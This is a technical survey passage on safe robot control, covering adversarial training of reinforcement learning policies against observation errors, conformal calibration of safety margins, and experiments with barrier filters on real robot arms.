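Training with random errors helped little. *Adversarial training*, in which the policy learns while it receives harmful observations, greatly reduced the cost in most tasks. It also reduced the reward when observations were correct, by 10% in Car-Run and 56% in Drone-Circle. The errors had the same maximum size in training and testing, so the results do not show how the policies would handle larger errors. Liu, Guo and colleagues add that adversarial training may be too expensive for real machines and unstable on complex problems.

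Low cost alone doesn't show that a defence works. In another task, Drone-Run, one alternative defence had zero cost under every type of error in the main comparison, but its reward was 0.3, compared with 346 for the undefended policy. An unsafe policy could also pass a standard robustness test, because that test uses errors that reduce reward, and these often kept the robot away from danger.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, tested policies against observation errors that are linked over time and can grow. In the Ball-Run task, the undefended policy had a cost of 241.5, compared with 29.3 for earlier adversarial training and 1.6 for their own defence, which trains the policy against an estimate of the highest future cost that wrong observations could cause. However, the earlier defence still had the lower cost in all four tasks under the errors it was trained for. In Ball-Circle,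 for example, its cost was 8.6, compared with 15.6 for the new method.

Xu and colleagues report their largest improvement, a factor of about 190, in Car-Run, where the new method had a cost of 0.18 and a policy trained with random errors had a cost of 34.5. A policy from the earlier adversarial training already had a cost of only 0.36 there. In the same task, the undefended policy had a cost of 54.5 under random errors, but only 30.8 under the supposedly worst-case errors. Passing such a test therefore doesn't prove that no worse error exists. Both studies used only simulations.

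### Setting a margin from past errors

*Conformal calibration* turns logged prediction errors into a margin without assuming that they follow a normal distribution or any other particular one. Suppose the warehouse robot has recorded 99 barrier losses. If the next loss comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the losses are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded loss, which the designer uses as the margin. A 99.9% margin needs at least 999 recorded losses.

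The argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the errors carries no information. Successive errors on a moving robot seldom satisfy this. A margin that covers 90% of single steps also doesn't cover 90% of whole runs. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) mentions the simplest correction, which is to add up the failure probabilities of all the steps. Covering 95% of 100-step runs this way requires 99.95% coverage at each step and at least 1,999 recorded errors.

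Changing the margin can also invalidate its calibration, because a smaller margin lets the robot drive closer to obstacles, where its errors may be larger than those in the log. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this by calculating the largest shift in the data that a policy update could cause and calibrating for that shift.

A *sliding window* keeps only the latest errors. *Robust Indoor Localization via Conformal Methods and Variational Bayesian Adaptive Filtering* (2025) assumes that the errors within each window are approximately exchangeable, and bounds the gap between actual and intended coverage by a constant divided by the square root of the window length. A longer window tightens this bound but reacts more slowly. Suppose the floor becomes slippery and every new error is larger than all the old ones. With a 90% target and a window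 of 100 errors, the margin stays at its old level until the window contains ten new errors. With a window of 1,000, this takes 100 new errors, or ten seconds at ten steps a second. The window restores coverage if the new conditions last, but it cannot protect the robot during the change.

*Weighted* versions instead give more weight to past data that resemble the current situation. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) notes that they address cases where the inputs differ between training and use. They still need relevant data. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), coverage was too low at the start of the experiments and improved later, so the designers trained the first model on enough data before the controller started.

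*Adaptive conformal inference* adjusts the margin after every error. It stores a number r, uses a margin that covers a fraction 1 − r of past errors, and then updates r:

r ← r + η(p − e)

Here p is the target error rate, η is a step size, and e is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. Over a long run, the share of errors beyond the margin approaches p, even if conditions change, but the rule does not limit the risk at any particular moment. For example, if r starts at 0.1, with p = 0.1 and η = 0.01, twelve errors in a row can exceed the margin before the rule switches to its largest margin.

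*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends this kind of long-run guarantee to machines that cannot measure the rate of change of their state, and tests the method on a simulated quadcopter.

The standard rule also makes the same correction however severe the violation. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes the correction larger after a severe violation. In MountainCar, a simulated driving task, with a target violation rate of 10%, this reduced the actual rate from 5.98% to 1.53% and the average violation cost by 79%. But using the standard rule with a stricter target of 1% worked better in this test, with a violation rate of 0.89%, a lower violation cost and a slightly better task score.

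Trakas and colleagues instead test whether a smaller margin is adequate before the controller uses it. In their example, the evidence for a margin starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.05 after each step within the margin and by 0.55 after each step beyond it. The margin passes if the evidence reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps. If every step has at least a 10% chance of exceeding the margin, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the operator may check it after every step. A fixed-length test would need only 29 steps, all within the margin, for the same confidence, but the operator could not keep extending it until it passed.

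In 200 simulated runs of a robot in a maze, each method had to keep the chance that the next error would exceed the margin to at most 30%. Adaptive conformal inference broke this limit at least once in 99.5% of runs. The proposed method never broke it, which supports a true rate below 1.5% of runs. One version of the proposed method had an average margin 48% smaller than the worst-case margin.

However, the method needs a known margin that is always large enough and a known limit on how fast the risk can rise after a test. A limit of 30% per step is also very loose. With that version's settings, the bound on the probability of leaving the safe set reaches 100% only five steps after the controller could first use a smaller margin.

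### Barrier filters on real robots

*Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) compares assumed and measured errors on a Franka Research 3 robot arm. The arm had to keep its position along one axis below 0.3 metres. The disturbance came mainly from model errors, which were far larger on the real arm than in simulation.

An ordinary barrier filter, which assumed no disturbance, violated the limit. Adding a disturbance observer improved safety, but violations still occurred because the observer's estimates were sometimes wrong. The researchers then compared the observer's remaining errors with two conformal bounds. A fixed bound, calculated beforehand from recorded data, did not adjust when the spread of the errors changed. An adaptive bound with a 90% target contained the errors well. That target still allows one error in ten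 to exceed the bound, so the arm also needs some extra distance from the limit.

A tester can also apply a disturbance of known size. *Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots* (2025) applied a constant 6 volts to the waist joint of a robot arm, which pushed the arm's tip towards a virtual wall. The arm's ordinary controller resisted the push, so the arm followed its path well before reaching the wall. It still crossed the wall when the safety filter used only the nominal model, so good tracking was not evidence that the filter would work. When the filter accounted for the disturbance, the arm stayed on the safe side.

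In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) went further and let a real robot keep learning while it played air hockey. Their theory guarantees that any violations stay bounded if the disturbances are bounded, so an operator would again need to measure the disturbances to know how large a violation to expect.

Short demonstrations can miss failures that appear only with repetition. *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation* (2021) describes a group of small robots that repeatedly crossed paths near the centre of a circle. When the barrier had no margin for disturbances, the first violation came after five repetitions, so a shorter test would have found none. The researchers attributed this and later violations to network delays, model errors and wheel slip.
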